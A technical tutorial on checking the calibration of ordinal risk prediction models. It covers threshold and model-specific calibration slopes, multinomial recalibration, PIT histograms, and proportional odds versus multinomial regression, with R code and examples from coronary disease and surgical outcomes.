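An ordinal model can be well calibrated at one threshold between grades and badly calibrated at another. A model of coronary artery disease might give the right risk of having any disease but exaggerate how much patients differ in their risk of three-vessel disease. A single slope would average over the two thresholds, so the analyst needs a slope and a curve for each.

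### The cumulative logit model

The usual ordinal model is the cumulative logit model with proportional odds, which many people simply call ordinal logistic regression. For an outcome Y with K ordered categories and inputs x₁ to x_Q, it is

logit P(Y ≥ k) = α_k + β₁x₁ + … + β_Q·x_Q, for k = 2, …, K.

The proportional odds model for K grades consists of K−1 logistic regressions, one per threshold. Each has its own intercept α_k, but they all share one set of weights. The proportional odds assumption is that a one-unit rise in x₁ multiplies the odds of being at or above a threshold by the same factor, exp(β₁), at every threshold. With 11 predictors and five grades, the model has 15 coefficients (11 weights and 4 intercepts), compared with 48 if each threshold had its own weights.

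Suppose the four intercepts are 0.85, −0.20, −1.10 and −2.20, and the weighted inputs sum to 0 for patient A and 1 for patient B. Converting each logit to a probability gives the following.

| Threshold | Intercept | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any disease | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| At least one-vessel disease | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| At least two-vessel disease | −1.10 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
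| Three-vessel disease | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

B's odds are 2.72 times A's in every row. The probability of a single category is the difference between neighbouring thresholds:

P(Y = k) = P(Y ≥ k) − P(Y ≥ k+1),

where P(Y ≥ 1) is 1 and P(Y ≥ K+1) is 0. For patient A this gives 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 for the five grades, and for patient B about 0.14, 0.17, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.23.

The predicted probability of a middle category rises and then falls as a patient's overall risk increases. Its maximum is tanh(d/4), where d is the difference between the intercepts on either side of the category. For non-obstructive stenosis d is 1.05, so no patient can have a predicted probability above 26%. Edlinger and colleagues saw such limits when they fitted this model to real patients.

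### The steps

As with a yes-or-no outcome, the check needs only the predictions and the outcomes.

1. For threshold k, add up each case's predicted probabilities for category k and every higher category. Call the total v.
2. Code the outcome as 1 if the case is in category k or higher, and 0 otherwise.
3. Fit the two recalibration regressions with v as the prediction. The first gives the threshold slope b, and the second gives calibration-in-the-large.
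4. Draw a smoothed curve of the 0s and 1s against v, with the diagonal.
5. Repeat for the other thresholds.

If patient A turns out to have two-vessel disease, she contributes the outcomes 1, 1, 1 and 0 to the four regressions, with predictions of 0.70, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.10. In R, with the categories numbered from 1 to K in `y` and one column of probabilities per category in `P`, the whole procedure is a short loop:

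```
K <- ncol(P)
for (k in 2:K) {
  v <- rowSums(P[, k:K, drop = FALSE])
  event <- as.numeric(y >= k)
  L <- qlogis(v)
  slope <- coef(glm(event ~ L, family = binomial))[2]
  in_the_large <- coef(glm(event ~ offset(L), family = binomial))
  print(c(k, in_the_large, slope))
  plot(lowess(v, event, iter = 0), type = "l", xlim = 0:1, ylim = 0:1)
  abline(0, 1, lty = 3)
}
```

Some programs model the probability of being at or below a cut instead of at or above it. Reversing the event changes the sign of calibration-in-the-large but does not change the slope.

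### Why the slopes are not 1 on the development data

An ordinary logistic regression has a calibration slope of 1 on its own development data because of its score equations. A cumulative logit model also solves one score equation for each predictor, but that equation combines all K−1 thresholds, so the slope at any particular threshold need not be 1.

With a single predictor, the calibration slope at threshold k is β_k/β, where β is the weight that the ordinal model uses at every threshold and β_k is the weight that a separate logistic regression would estimate for threshold k. This is because the recalibration model, which multiplies β by a slope b, can reproduce the separate regression exactly by setting b·β = β_k. If the separate weights are 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 and the shared weight is 0.50, the slopes are 1.20, 1.00, 0.90 and 0.80. With several predictors the slope is no longer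 a simple ratio, but it still measures how far the shared weights are from the ones that fit that threshold best.

Edlinger and colleagues fitted a cumulative logit model with 11 predictors to 4,888 patients with suspected coronary disease in Innsbruck. An older yes-or-no model had a slope of 0.63 on the same patients. These are the slopes on the development data.

| Threshold | Slope | Category | Slope |
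|---|---|---|---|
| | | No disease | 1.13 |
| Any disease | 1.13 | Non-obstructive stenosis | 0.82 |
| At least one-vessel disease | 0.91 | One-vessel disease | 0.82 |
| At least two-vessel disease | 0.95 | Two-vessel disease | 1.06 |
| Three-vessel disease | 0.89 | Three-vessel disease | 0.89 |

Calibration-in-the-large was between 0.00 and 0.02 at the four thresholds. It was close to 0 because each threshold has its own intercept, but the intercept equations don't force it to be exactly 0.

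An ordinal model's threshold slopes on validation data therefore need to be compared with its slopes on the development data. A slope of 0.89 for three-vessel disease in new patients would be no worse than this model's slope in the patients it was fitted to.

### Thresholds or categories

The right-hand half of the table uses the same procedure with a different event. For category k, the outcome is 1 if the case is in exactly that category and 0 otherwise, and the prediction is the model's probability for that category. For this half, the loop uses `P[, k]` and `y == k` and starts from category 1.

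Checking the lowest and highest categories repeats two of the threshold checks, which is why 1.13 and 0.89 each appear twice in the table. "No disease" is the opposite of "any disease", and the highest category is the same event as the highest threshold. Five grades therefore need seven different checks, four for the thresholds and three for the middle categories.

Edlinger and colleagues advise choosing the view that matches the decision. If a cardiologist refers patients whose risk of at least one-vessel disease is above some level, the calibration of that predicted risk matters most. If each grade leads to a different treatment, the calibration of each grade's predicted risk matters. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues describe a decision of the second kind in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (2017), where a woman is pregnant but the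 pregnancy doesn't show on ultrasound. Doctors might repeat a urine test after two weeks if the pregnancy has probably failed, repeat the scan after one week if it is probably in the womb, and repeat the scan and a hormone test after two days if it is probably ectopic (growing outside the womb).

Small errors at two neighbouring thresholds can add up to a large error in the category between them. If a model predicts 0.70 for any disease and 0.45 for at least one-vessel disease, and the true rates are 0.73 and 0.42, each prediction is off by only three percentage points. But the predicted probability of non-obstructive stenosis is 0.25, about a fifth below the true rate of 0.31. Similarly, in the Innsbruck model, the slope is 0.82 for one-vessel disease but 0.91 and 0.95 for the thresholds on either side.

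### Nested outcomes and rare grades

The outcomes at the four thresholds are nested, so a patient with three-vessel disease counts as an event at all four. The slopes come from the same patients and largely the same events, so their errors tend to be in the same direction.

To work out the size of the effect for the four intercepts used above, suppose the model is exactly right and the validation sample has 1,000 patients, 200 at each of five levels of risk (weighted inputs that sum to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). The usual formula for the slope's standard error then gives these results.

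| Event | Expected events | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Any disease | 681 | 0.11 |
| At least one-vessel disease | 455 | 0.10 |
| At least two-vessel disease | 271 | 0.11 |
| Three-vessel disease | 118 | 0.16 |
| Exactly non-obstructive stenosis | 226 | 0.46 |
| Exactly one-vessel disease | 184 | 0.34 |
| Exactly two-vessel disease | 154 | 0.19 |

The slopes at neighbouring thresholds have a correlation of about 0.6, and the slopes at the lowest and highest thresholds about 0.2. Four slopes of 0.85 are therefore much weaker evidence of overfitting than slopes of 0.85 from four independent studies would be. The correlation makes it easier to tell whether two slopes differ, because their shared error cancels. The difference between the slopes for any disease and for at least one-vessel disease has a standard error of 0.095, compared with 0.146 if they were independent. To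 get intervals that reflect this correlation from real data, an analyst can draw bootstrap samples of whole patients and compute all the slopes in each sample.

The highest threshold usually has the fewest events, so it limits how well a sample can test calibration. In Innsbruck, 429 of the 4,888 patients had three-vessel disease. At that rate, a validation study needs about 1,140 patients to reach the old minimum of 100 events for a slope, and about 2,280 to reach 200 events for a curve. The middle thresholds would reach both numbers with far fewer patients. If few patients have the lowest grade, the lowest threshold has a similar problem because it has few non-events.

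The middle categories have by far the largest standard errors, even though non-obstructive stenosis has nearly twice as many events as three-vessel disease. The model limits how high the probability of a middle category can go, so predictions of non-obstructive stenosis range only from 17% to 25% in this example, and a slope is imprecise when the logits hardly vary. A slope of 0.6 or 1.4 for a middle category may therefore mean very little, and the calibration curve, together with a histogram of the predictions, is easier to interpret.

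### Recalibrating all the categories together

Checking one event at a time leaves out the model's other predictions for the same patient. A method that uses all of them comes from multinomial logistic regression, a model for unordered outcomes. Multinomial logistic regression uses one category as the reference and models the log of the ratio of each other category's probability to the reference category's. With K categories, each of the K−1 comparisons has its own linear predictor and weights.

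To check such models, van Hoorde, Vergouwe and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing calibration of multinomial risk prediction models*, fitted a second multinomial regression whose inputs are the first model's linear predictors. For three categories with predicted probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, let Z₂ = ln(p₂/p₁) and Z₃ = ln(p₃/p₁). The recalibration model is

ln[P(Y=2)/P(Y=1)] = a₂ + b₂Z₂ + c₂Z₃

ln[P(Y=3)/P(Y=1)] = a₃ + c₃Z₂ + b₃Z₃.

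If the predictions are right, both b's are 1 and the a's and c's are 0. It is tempting to drop the c's, so that each comparison depends only on its own linear predictor. Van Calster and colleagues warn that the result then depends on which category is the reference. The algebra shows why. With the c's at 0, subtracting the first equation from the second gives

ln[P(Y=3)/P(Y=2)] = a₃ − a₂ + b₃Z₃ − b₂Z₂.

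The original model's prediction for this comparison is Z₃ − Z₂. The right-hand side is a multiple of that prediction only if b₂ and b₃ are equal, so an analyst who had chosen category 2 as the reference would have needed a nonzero c. Keeping the c's makes the corrected probabilities the same for every choice of reference, but it requires more coefficients, K(K−1) in total, which is 20 for five grades.

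The flexible version replaces each straight-line term with a smooth spline. Because the Z's come from the predicted probabilities alone, this version can check any model, including an ordinal one. For each patient, it estimates how often each category occurs among patients with the same predicted probabilities for every category. *A spline-based tool to assess and visualize the calibration* (2015) applied it to six algorithms that sorted 5,909 ovarian tumours into five classes, using half of the patients for training and half for testing. Logistic regression and random forests were the best calibrated, and naive Bayes was the worst.

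Plotting these estimates against the predictions for one category gives a cloud of points, not the single line you get with a yes-or-no outcome. Patients with the same predicted probability of that category can get different estimates because their predicted probabilities of the other categories may be very different.

Two patients from the ordinal model above illustrate this. Both have a 20% predicted probability of non-obstructive stenosis. The high-risk patient has an 18% predicted probability of no disease and a 62% predicted probability of at least one-vessel disease, and the low-risk patient has the reverse. Suppose the model is miscalibrated by the amounts in the Innsbruck table, so that the true logits are 1.13 times the predicted ones for any disease and 0.91 times for at least one-vessel disease.

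| | Predicted, non-obstructive stenosis | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patient | 20% | 24% |
| Low-risk patient | 20% | 17% |

If there are equally many patients of each type, the average rate is about 20%, and a smoothed curve for this category would lie on the diagonal at that point, so the error would be visible only in the scatter. Some scatter also comes from chance, especially with many spline coefficients and few patients, so wide scatter in a small sample doesn't prove that the model is bad.

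Analysts can smooth the scatter into a curve for each category, or add up the estimates for category k and above to get a plot for each threshold. Edlinger and colleagues note that fitting a loess or spline curve to one yes-or-no outcome at a time is simpler. That method can't produce the scatter, but it may give much the same smoothed curves.

A multinomial recalibration model could in principle favour multinomial prediction models over ordinal ones. To check this, Edlinger and colleagues drew 516 plots comparing six versions of the flexible model, which differed in how they set up the regression and which logits they used as inputs. The differences were small, but there were fitting problems. One version gave an estimated calibration index of 18.3 for a model where the other five gave values between 0.005 and 0.015, along with a warning about fitted probabilities of 0 or 1. They also tried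 a cumulative logit model with separate weights for each threshold as the recalibration model, but it nearly always failed with an error. In such a model the lines for different thresholds can cross, which would make the predicted probability of three-vessel disease higher than that of at least two-vessel disease.

### Outcomes with many values

Some outcomes have dozens or hundreds of ordered values, such as a blood test result or a length of stay. The cumulative logit model can handle them by giving each distinct value except the lowest its own intercept. The `orm` function in rms fits such models efficiently even with very many intercepts, according to R Documentation's *Ordinal Regression Model*. *Regression Modeling Strategies*, Harrell's manual for the package's November 2026 version, lists models for continuous outcomes that can also be censored, meaning that some exact values are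 unknown.

An outcome with 500 distinct values has 499 thresholds, which is too many to inspect a curve for each. R Documentation's *intCalibration* describes an rms function that draws curves for a few cutoffs on one plot. One of its examples models glycated haemoglobin, a measure of long-term blood sugar, from age, and draws curves for the cutoffs 5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5. The user has to fit the model with the options `x=TRUE` and `y=TRUE`, and lists the cutoffs in the argument `ycuts`.

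For each cutoff, the function compares the predicted probability of exceeding it with a smoothed estimate of how often cases exceeded it. It also prints the average predicted probability and the observed proportion above each cutoff, to check calibration-in-the-large. If the user doesn't choose cutoffs, the function spaces them with roughly equal numbers of cases between them and at least m cases beyond the outermost ones. The default m is 50, or a quarter of the cases if that is smaller, so the outermost curves may be based on only 50 events, compared with the old minimum of 200.

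The function can also plot predicted and observed probabilities against a predictor such as age, which can reveal errors that cancel out among cases with the same prediction. It can show that the model has the wrong form, such as the wrong link function, but it gives little evidence about overfitting because it uses the cases to which the model was fitted.

Bayesian statisticians often check an ordinal model with a bar graph of the observed and predicted number of cases in each category. In *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) call these graphs useless for this purpose, because the intercepts let even the simplest model match the overall frequencies. They recommend an isotonic regression plot for each cumulative probability instead, or K−1 plots for K categories, with consistency bands around the diagonal.

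They demonstrate this with two models of an outcome that has five possible values. One model contains a deliberate programming error. The bar graphs look fine for both models, but in the isotonic plots the faulty model's curves are S-shaped. This indicates that its probabilities are too moderate, so its threshold slopes would be above 1.

### One histogram for all the thresholds

The probability integral transform (PIT) combines every threshold into one number per case, the predicted probability of an outcome at or below the one that occurred. If a model gives a patient a 30% chance of spending 80 days or fewer at home after an operation, and she spends exactly 80, her PIT value is 0.30. When the predictions are right, a histogram of the PIT values should be flat, because a tenth of patients should have outcomes in the lowest tenth of their own predicted distributions, another tenth in the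 next, and so on.

A hump in the middle of the histogram means the predicted distributions are too wide, because outcomes rarely fall in their tails. Peaks at both ends mean the distributions are too narrow. Values clustered on the right mean outcomes are higher than the model predicted.

With few categories, the PIT values bunch together and the histogram isn't flat even for a perfect model. Säilynoja and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to draw a random number from the observed category's range of cumulative probabilities. Patient A has a 55% chance of a grade below one-vessel disease and a 75% chance of one-vessel disease or less. If she has one-vessel disease, her PIT value is a random number between 0.55 and 0.75.

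A flat histogram is only weak evidence of calibration. A model that used no predictors and gave every patient the outcome distribution of the whole population would also have evenly spread PIT values. The histogram pools all patients, so opposite errors for high-risk and low-risk patients can cancel, as they can in calibration-in-the-large.

### A model of days out of hospital

Roesler, Boyle and colleagues (2026) used several of these checks in *Predicting days alive and out of hospital using ordinal-binning gradient-boosting regression*. Their model predicts how many of the 90 days after an operation a patient will spend alive and out of hospital, from 0 to 89. They developed it on 2.2 million adults who had surgery in New Zealand between 2010 and 2022, and tested it on 168,750 who had surgery in 2024.

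The outcome values cluster near the maximum and at 0. In the test data, 21% of patients had the maximum of 89 days, and 90% had about 78 or more. Only 34 patients had exactly 1 day, but 1,698 had 0 because they died in hospital or never left it.

The model, OrdBoost, divides the outcome into 12 ordered bins, which are wide at the low end (1 to 30 days, for example) and one day wide from 85 days up. It fits a separate set of boosted decision trees for each of the 11 thresholds, so it makes no proportional odds assumption, but its predictions can contradict each other. For example, the trees might give a patient a 6% chance of at most 30 days and a 4% chance of at most 60. The model then runs an isotonic regression across that patient's thresholds, which replaces both with 5%. Because this step changes the probabilities, an analyst should check calibration after it.

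Roesler and colleagues compared OrdBoost with NGBoost, an existing method that also predicts a whole distribution. They adapted the PIT to handle the spikes at 0 and 89 days and scored each histogram by its distance from a flat one, so lower scores are better.

| | OrdBoost | NGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the PIT histogram from flat | 0.055 | 0.133 |
| Shape of the histogram | values pile up on the right | hump in the middle |
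| Average error over all thresholds (CRPS, in days) | 2.95 | 3.86 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) in effect adds up the Brier score at every possible threshold. Unlike the PIT, it penalises a model that doesn't use the predictors. OrdBoost scored 30% better than a baseline that gave every patient the overall distribution, and NGBoost scored 8% better.

They also subtracted the average predicted probability of at most y days out of hospital from the share of patients who had at most y days, for every y from 0 to 89. This checks calibration-in-the-large at each daily threshold. The difference was negative at every threshold for OrdBoost, so it predicted too few days, which agrees with its PIT histogram. NGBoost predicted too many days at thresholds below about 40 and above 85, and too few in between.

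Prediction intervals showed a similar pattern. OrdBoost's 95% intervals contained the true number of days out of hospital for 97% of patients and were 26 days wide on average. But that average mostly reflects patients who recovered quickly. One patient with 0 days out of hospital had an interval from 0 to 85, and one with 20 days had an interval from 0 to 87.

The PIT, the cumulative differences and the interval coverage all average over patients, most of whom went home within two weeks. They can't show whether 20% of the patients given a 20% chance of 0 days by OrdBoost actually had 0 days. Each of the 11 thresholds is a yes-or-no prediction, so a slope and a smoothed curve for each would show this directly. The test data contain enough patients with 0 days to draw the curve for the lowest threshold. A hospital repeating the check on 5,000 of its own operations would expect only about 50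 patients with 0 days, too few for a reliable slope at the threshold that matters most to the sickest patients.

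## Tell overfitting from a failed proportional odds assumption

When proportional odds fails, an ordinal model's calibration slopes are usually above 1 at some thresholds and below 1 at others, even if the model is not overfitted. An analyst who sees a slope of 0.7 at the highest threshold may blame overfitting and collect data on more patients, which would not change the slope. Another slope, calculated under the ordinal model itself, helps to distinguish overfitting from a failure of proportional odds.

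### Slopes of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7 with no overfitting

With one predictor x, the calibration slope at threshold k is β_k/β, where β_k is the weight that fits that threshold and β is the model's shared weight. The sample size doesn't appear in this ratio.

The shared weight β is a compromise between the separate weights. *Checking proportionality of odds* (2023), a blog post, expects it to be some "appropriately-weighted average" of them. The score equation for β shows what the weighting depends on:

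Σ x · Σ_k (Y_k − V_k)·(P_{k−1} + P_k) = 0.

The outer sum is over patients and the inner one over thresholds. Y_k is 1 if the patient is at or above threshold k and 0 otherwise, V_k is the predicted probability that Y_k is 1, and P_{k−1} and P_k are the predicted probabilities of the two grades on either side of the threshold. The last factor gives more weight to a threshold between two common grades than to one between two rare grades.

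In the following example, an illness has four grades and x is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| Threshold | True logit | Model's weight | Threshold slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild or worse | 1 + 1.3x | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Moderate or worse | 0 + 1.0x | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Severe | −1 + 0.7x | 1.0 | 0.7 |

With unlimited data, the shared weight is about 1.0, because the lowest and highest thresholds pull it in opposite directions about equally. The model's predictions don't look extreme enough for whether patients are ill at all, and look too extreme for whether they are severely ill. For a patient with x = 2, the model predicts about a 70% chance of severe illness, but the true chance is 60%.

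The three true lines cross at x = −3.33. For a patient with x = −4, the equations give a 1.5% chance of mild or worse illness and a 2.2% chance of severe illness, which is impossible. Only about 1 patient in 2,300 has an x below −3.33, so the lines can be almost exactly right for nearly everyone, but the real relations must bend to avoid crossing. The proportional odds model never makes this error because its lines are parallel.

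A threshold slope can even be negative. *The proportional odds restriction* (2025) describes a predictor whose effect changes direction depending on which categories are compared. If it were the only predictor in the model, β_k and β would have opposite signs at some threshold.

With several predictors, the threshold slopes can miss a failure of the assumption. Suppose a model gives two independent predictors with equal variance a weight of 1 each, but the right weights at some threshold are 1.3 and 0.7. The errors nearly cancel, so the slope at that threshold is about 0.97.

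### The model-specific slope

For a binary model, the recalibration regression has the same form as the model it checks. Edlinger and colleagues extend this to ordinal models and call the result the model-specific slope. For a proportional odds model, the recalibration regression is another proportional odds model, with the first model's linear predictor as its only input:

logit P(Y ≥ k) = a_k + b·L.

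There is an intercept for each threshold but only one slope, b. With the outcomes in `y` and one column of predicted probabilities per category in `P`, the R code is

```
L <- qlogis(rowSums(P[, 2:ncol(P)]))
rms::lrm(y ~ L)
```

Here L is the logit for the lowest threshold. The logits for the other thresholds differ from L only by constants, so using any of them instead would give the same slope.

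The model-specific slope is exactly 1 on the development data, by the same algebra as for an ordinary logistic regression. It also stays at 1 in a large new sample from the same population when proportional odds fails, because the recalibration regression estimates the best single multiplier for all the thresholds, and the original fit already includes it. In the four-grade example, the model-specific slope is 1.0 although the threshold slopes are 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7. Edlinger and colleagues therefore consider it inappropriate as a measure of an ordinal model's calibration.

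The same blindness makes it useful for measuring overfitting. Overfitting adds noise to the linear predictor, which all the thresholds share, so it lowers every threshold slope by about the same proportion:

threshold slope on new cases ≈ threshold slope with unlimited data × model-specific slope.

If overfitting gave the example model a model-specific slope of 0.85, its threshold slopes would be about 1.1, 0.85 and 0.6.

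| | Threshold slopes similar | Threshold slopes differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model-specific slope near 1 | no sign of either fault | proportional odds fails |
| Model-specific slope below 1 | overfitting | both |

When the new cases come from another setting, a low model-specific slope can also have other causes, such as predictors being measured differently there.

Chance can make threshold slopes differ too. In *Assessing the Proportional Odds Assumption and Its Impact*, Harrell (2022) simulated ten trials of 210 patients in which the treatment's true odds ratio was 0.3 at all six cutoffs of the outcome. In one trial, the estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.26 to 1.00. An analyst should compute a bootstrap interval for the difference between two threshold slopes before concluding that the proportional odds assumption failed.

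Threshold slopes on the development data can also help detect a failure of proportional odds, because overfitting doesn't pull them all down in that data. R Documentation presents the curves from `intCalibration` as a check of this assumption.

### Simulations with 200,000 cases

Edlinger and colleagues compared four kinds of model in 20 simulated scenarios. Two of them, the cumulative logit model and the adjacent-category model, assume proportional odds. The adjacent-category model predicts the odds of each grade against the grade just below it and gives a predictor the same effect at every step. Multinomial regression ignores the order of the grades. The stereotype model is a compromise that uses one set of weights and multiplies it by a different factor for each grade.

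The true model was multinomial in 11 scenarios and a cumulative logit model with proportional odds in the other nine. The main scenarios had three grades and four predictors. In the multinomial ones, each predictor was normally distributed within each grade. Its average rose from grade to grade by equal steps in "even" scenarios and by unequal steps in "uneven" ones. In an uneven scenario, one predictor might average 0, 0.1 and 0.6 in the three grades, so that it hardly separated the lower two, while another averaged 0, 0.6 and 0.6 and did not separate the upper two.

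They fitted and evaluated each model on the same 200,000 cases, enough to make overfitting negligible. These are the results for the cumulative logit model when the true model was multinomial. The typical error is the root mean squared difference between the predicted and true risks, in percentage points.

| Averages | Grades | Lower threshold slope | Upper threshold slope | Middle grade slope | Model-specific slope | Typical error |
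|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | equally common | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| Even | 55%, 30%, 15% | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.6 |
| Uneven | equally common | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 7.5 |
| Uneven | 55%, 30%, 15% | 1.11 | 0.85 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 5.8 |

Multinomial regression had slopes of 0.99 or 1.00 throughout and a typical error of 0.2 points. The models hardly differed in how well they ranked patients.

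The adjacent-category model was also nearly perfect in the even scenarios, because they have the equal steps that its version of proportional odds requires. The cumulative logit model was slightly wrong in those scenarios. "Proportional odds" is a different assumption in each model, so evidence for one version doesn't support the others.

The most extreme slope came from a scenario with four grades, whose prevalences were 45%, 30%, 20% and 5%. One predictor mainly separated the lowest grade from the rest, and the other two mainly separated the lower two grades from the upper two. A proportional odds model must combine all three into one score. The model's slope for the second grade was −0.08, so cases with a higher predicted probability of that grade had it slightly less often. The threshold slopes were 0.81, 1.39 and 1.12, but the model-specific slope was 1.00.

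In the table's third scenario, the stereotype model had slopes of 1.00 at both thresholds and for all three grades, and its calibration curves were also good. But its typical error was 6.3 points, not much better than the cumulative logit model's 7.5. Its calibration was good despite these errors because they cancelled out among cases with the same prediction.

When proportional odds was true, the multinomial model had the wrong form. Its typical error was never above 1.4 points and its threshold slopes were between 0.98 and 1.00, even though its slope for the second grade looked serious, at 1.34 to 1.39 in five of the nine scenarios.

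When the truth was multinomial, the cumulative logit model's typical error ranged from 1.2 to 10 points. This is the main evidence that wrongly assuming proportional odds does more harm than needlessly dropping the assumption. The upper end is probably not typical of real data, because Edlinger and colleagues chose the additional scenarios to make miscalibration as large as possible.

### Development sets of 100 and 500

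To study overfitting, they drew 200 development sets of 100 cases each and 200 sets of 500 cases each for every main scenario, and tested every model on the 200,000 cases. The results for the scenario with uneven averages and equally common grades can be used to check the approximation above.

| Development cases | Model-specific slope | Lower threshold slope | Upper threshold slope | Approximation |
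|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.86 | |
| 500 | 0.98 | 1.19 | 0.84 | 1.19 and 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.76 | 1.08 and 0.77 |

With 100 cases, overfitting hides the failure of proportional odds at the lower threshold by bringing the slope to 1.07, close to the ideal value of 1. At the upper threshold, both problems lower the slope.

The next table compares the typical errors, in percentage points, of the cumulative logit model ("PO") and the multinomial model. The grades are equally common in all three rows.

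| True model | 100 cases: PO | 100 cases: multinomial | 500 cases: PO | 500 cases: multinomial | 200,000 cases: PO | 200,000 cases: multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial, even | 8.0 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Multinomial, uneven | 11.0 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Proportional odds | 8.0 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

With 100 cases, the multinomial model was clearly worse in two rows and barely better in the row where proportional odds failed badly. With 500 cases, it was much better in that row and moderately worse in the others. The proportional odds assumption was false in the first row, but the proportional odds model still predicted better at both sample sizes because its bias was smaller than the noise in the multinomial model's extra weights.

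The extra weights cause the most overfitting for rare grades. In one scenario, proportional odds was true and 5% of cases had the highest grade, so a development set of 100 contained about five such cases. The slope at the highest threshold averaged 0.46 for the multinomial model and 0.83 for the cumulative logit model. With 500 development cases, the slopes were 0.87 and 0.97.

### The Innsbruck patients

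Edlinger and colleagues also fitted six models to the 4,888 Innsbruck patients. They added two continuation-ratio models, which predict the odds of going beyond a grade among patients who have reached it. One assumes proportional odds and the other has separate weights for each step.

Including intercepts, the proportional odds model has 15 coefficients here, the stereotype model has 18, and the model with separate weights has 48. Leaving out the intercepts, the rarest grade has 39 patients per coefficient for the proportional odds model, 31 for the stereotype model, and 10 for the model with separate weights. The slopes below are corrected for optimism with 200 bootstrap samples.

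| Model (coefficients) | Any disease | At least one-vessel | At least two-vessel | Three-vessel | Model-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial (48) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Continuation ratio, separate weights (48) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.65 to 0.98 |
| Stereotype (18) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Cumulative logit, proportional odds (15) | 1.12 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
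| Adjacent category, proportional odds (15) | 1.37 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Continuation ratio, proportional odds (15) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

The cumulative logit model's slope of 0.60 for three-vessel disease comes mostly from the failed proportional odds assumption. A slope that low would normally suggest severe overfitting, but the model has only 15 coefficients and a model-specific slope of 0.98, so overfitting explains only about 0.02 of the 0.40 shortfall. The bootstrap correction also lowered the model's threshold slopes by only 0.01 or 0.02 from their values on the development data. The multinomial model's slopes are instead similar at all thresholds, and all are slightly below 1.

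Age was one of the main reasons the proportional odds assumption failed. In the continuation-ratio model with separate weights, each extra year of age multiplied the odds of having any disease by 1.08. Among patients who had some disease, it multiplied the odds of having more than non-obstructive stenosis by only 1.015. The cumulative logit model used a factor of 1.06 at every threshold. A likelihood ratio test rejected proportional odds for age (p < 0.0001) and hypertension (p = 0.002), and three other predictors had p-values between 0.01 and 0.02.

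The proportional odds assumption also limited the predictions. The multinomial model gave some patients a 59% probability of non-obstructive stenosis, but the cumulative logit model never went above 39%. Its intercepts on either side of that grade differ by 1.67, so the highest probability it can give is tanh(1.67/4), or 39%. All six models ranked patients almost equally well, so comparing their discrimination would not have revealed any of this.

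### Few weights or many

For K grades and Q predictors, a proportional odds model has Q + K − 1 coefficients and a multinomial model has (Q + 1)(K − 1). The multinomial model's estimates are therefore noisier, but the proportional odds model is more biased when the predictors' weights differ between thresholds.

Edlinger and colleagues generally recommend multinomial regression for predicting ordered grades, because they believe that the proportional odds assumption often fails in medical prediction and that severe miscalibration is worse than some extra overfitting. They accept that multinomial regression needs larger samples. If a project can't reach the required size, they suggest discussing whether a proportional odds model is defensible or whether to wait for more data. Their results with 100 cases show that a proportional odds model can be the better choice in a small sample even when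 its assumption is false.

Harrell defends proportional odds with a data set of 148 patients and an outcome with seven levels, which he merged into five to compare three models by AIC. AIC adds twice the number of coefficients to a measure of misfit to estimate which model would predict new data best, and lower is better. The AIC was 407.6 for a proportional odds model (6 coefficients), 411.1 for a model that relaxed the assumption for the treatment only (9 coefficients) and 412.4 for a multinomial model (12 coefficients). Tests showed no evidence against proportional odds (p = 0.48 and 0.30), though with 148 patients they could have missed a moderate failure.

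He also calculates how badly the assumption must fail before a separate analysis of one threshold becomes more accurate. If the separate estimate of a log odds ratio is unbiased with variance u, and the shared estimate has a smaller variance v and a bias b, their mean squared errors are u and v + b². The shared estimate is therefore more accurate when |b| < √(u − v). For the treatment effect in his data, the shared odds ratio could be wrong by a factor of 1.34 at the best-placed cutoff and 2.77 at the worst before the separate estimate was as accurate.

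These factors shrink as the sample grows, because √(u − v) is proportional to 1/√n. With 4,888 patients instead of 148, all else equal, they would fall to about 1.05 and 1.19. Much of the disagreement between Harrell and Edlinger et al. is therefore about sample size. Shared weights will often predict better with a few hundred patients, but with several thousand, even modest differences between thresholds are worth modelling.

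Harrell also has a different task in mind, mostly estimating a treatment effect. In one of his simulations, a second variable tripled the odds of the outcome at the lower cutoffs and cut them to a third at the upper ones, yet the proportional odds model estimated the treatment's log odds ratio as −0.93, close to the true −1. He notes that the violation does affect the intercepts, and therefore the predicted probabilities, on which calibration depends. So a model that is good enough for comparing two treatments may not be good enough for telling a patient the risk of severe disease. Edlinger and colleagues say that their findings don't carry over directly to trials.

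### Partial proportional odds

A partial proportional odds model keeps shared weights for some predictors and gives others a separate weight at each threshold. In R, the VGAM package fits one with

```
vglm(y ~ x1 + x2, cumulative(reverse = TRUE, parallel = FALSE ~ x1))
```

which relaxes the assumption for x1 only. Each relaxed predictor adds K − 2 coefficients. Relaxing age and hypertension in the Innsbruck model would raise the total from 15 to 21, far below the multinomial model's 48.

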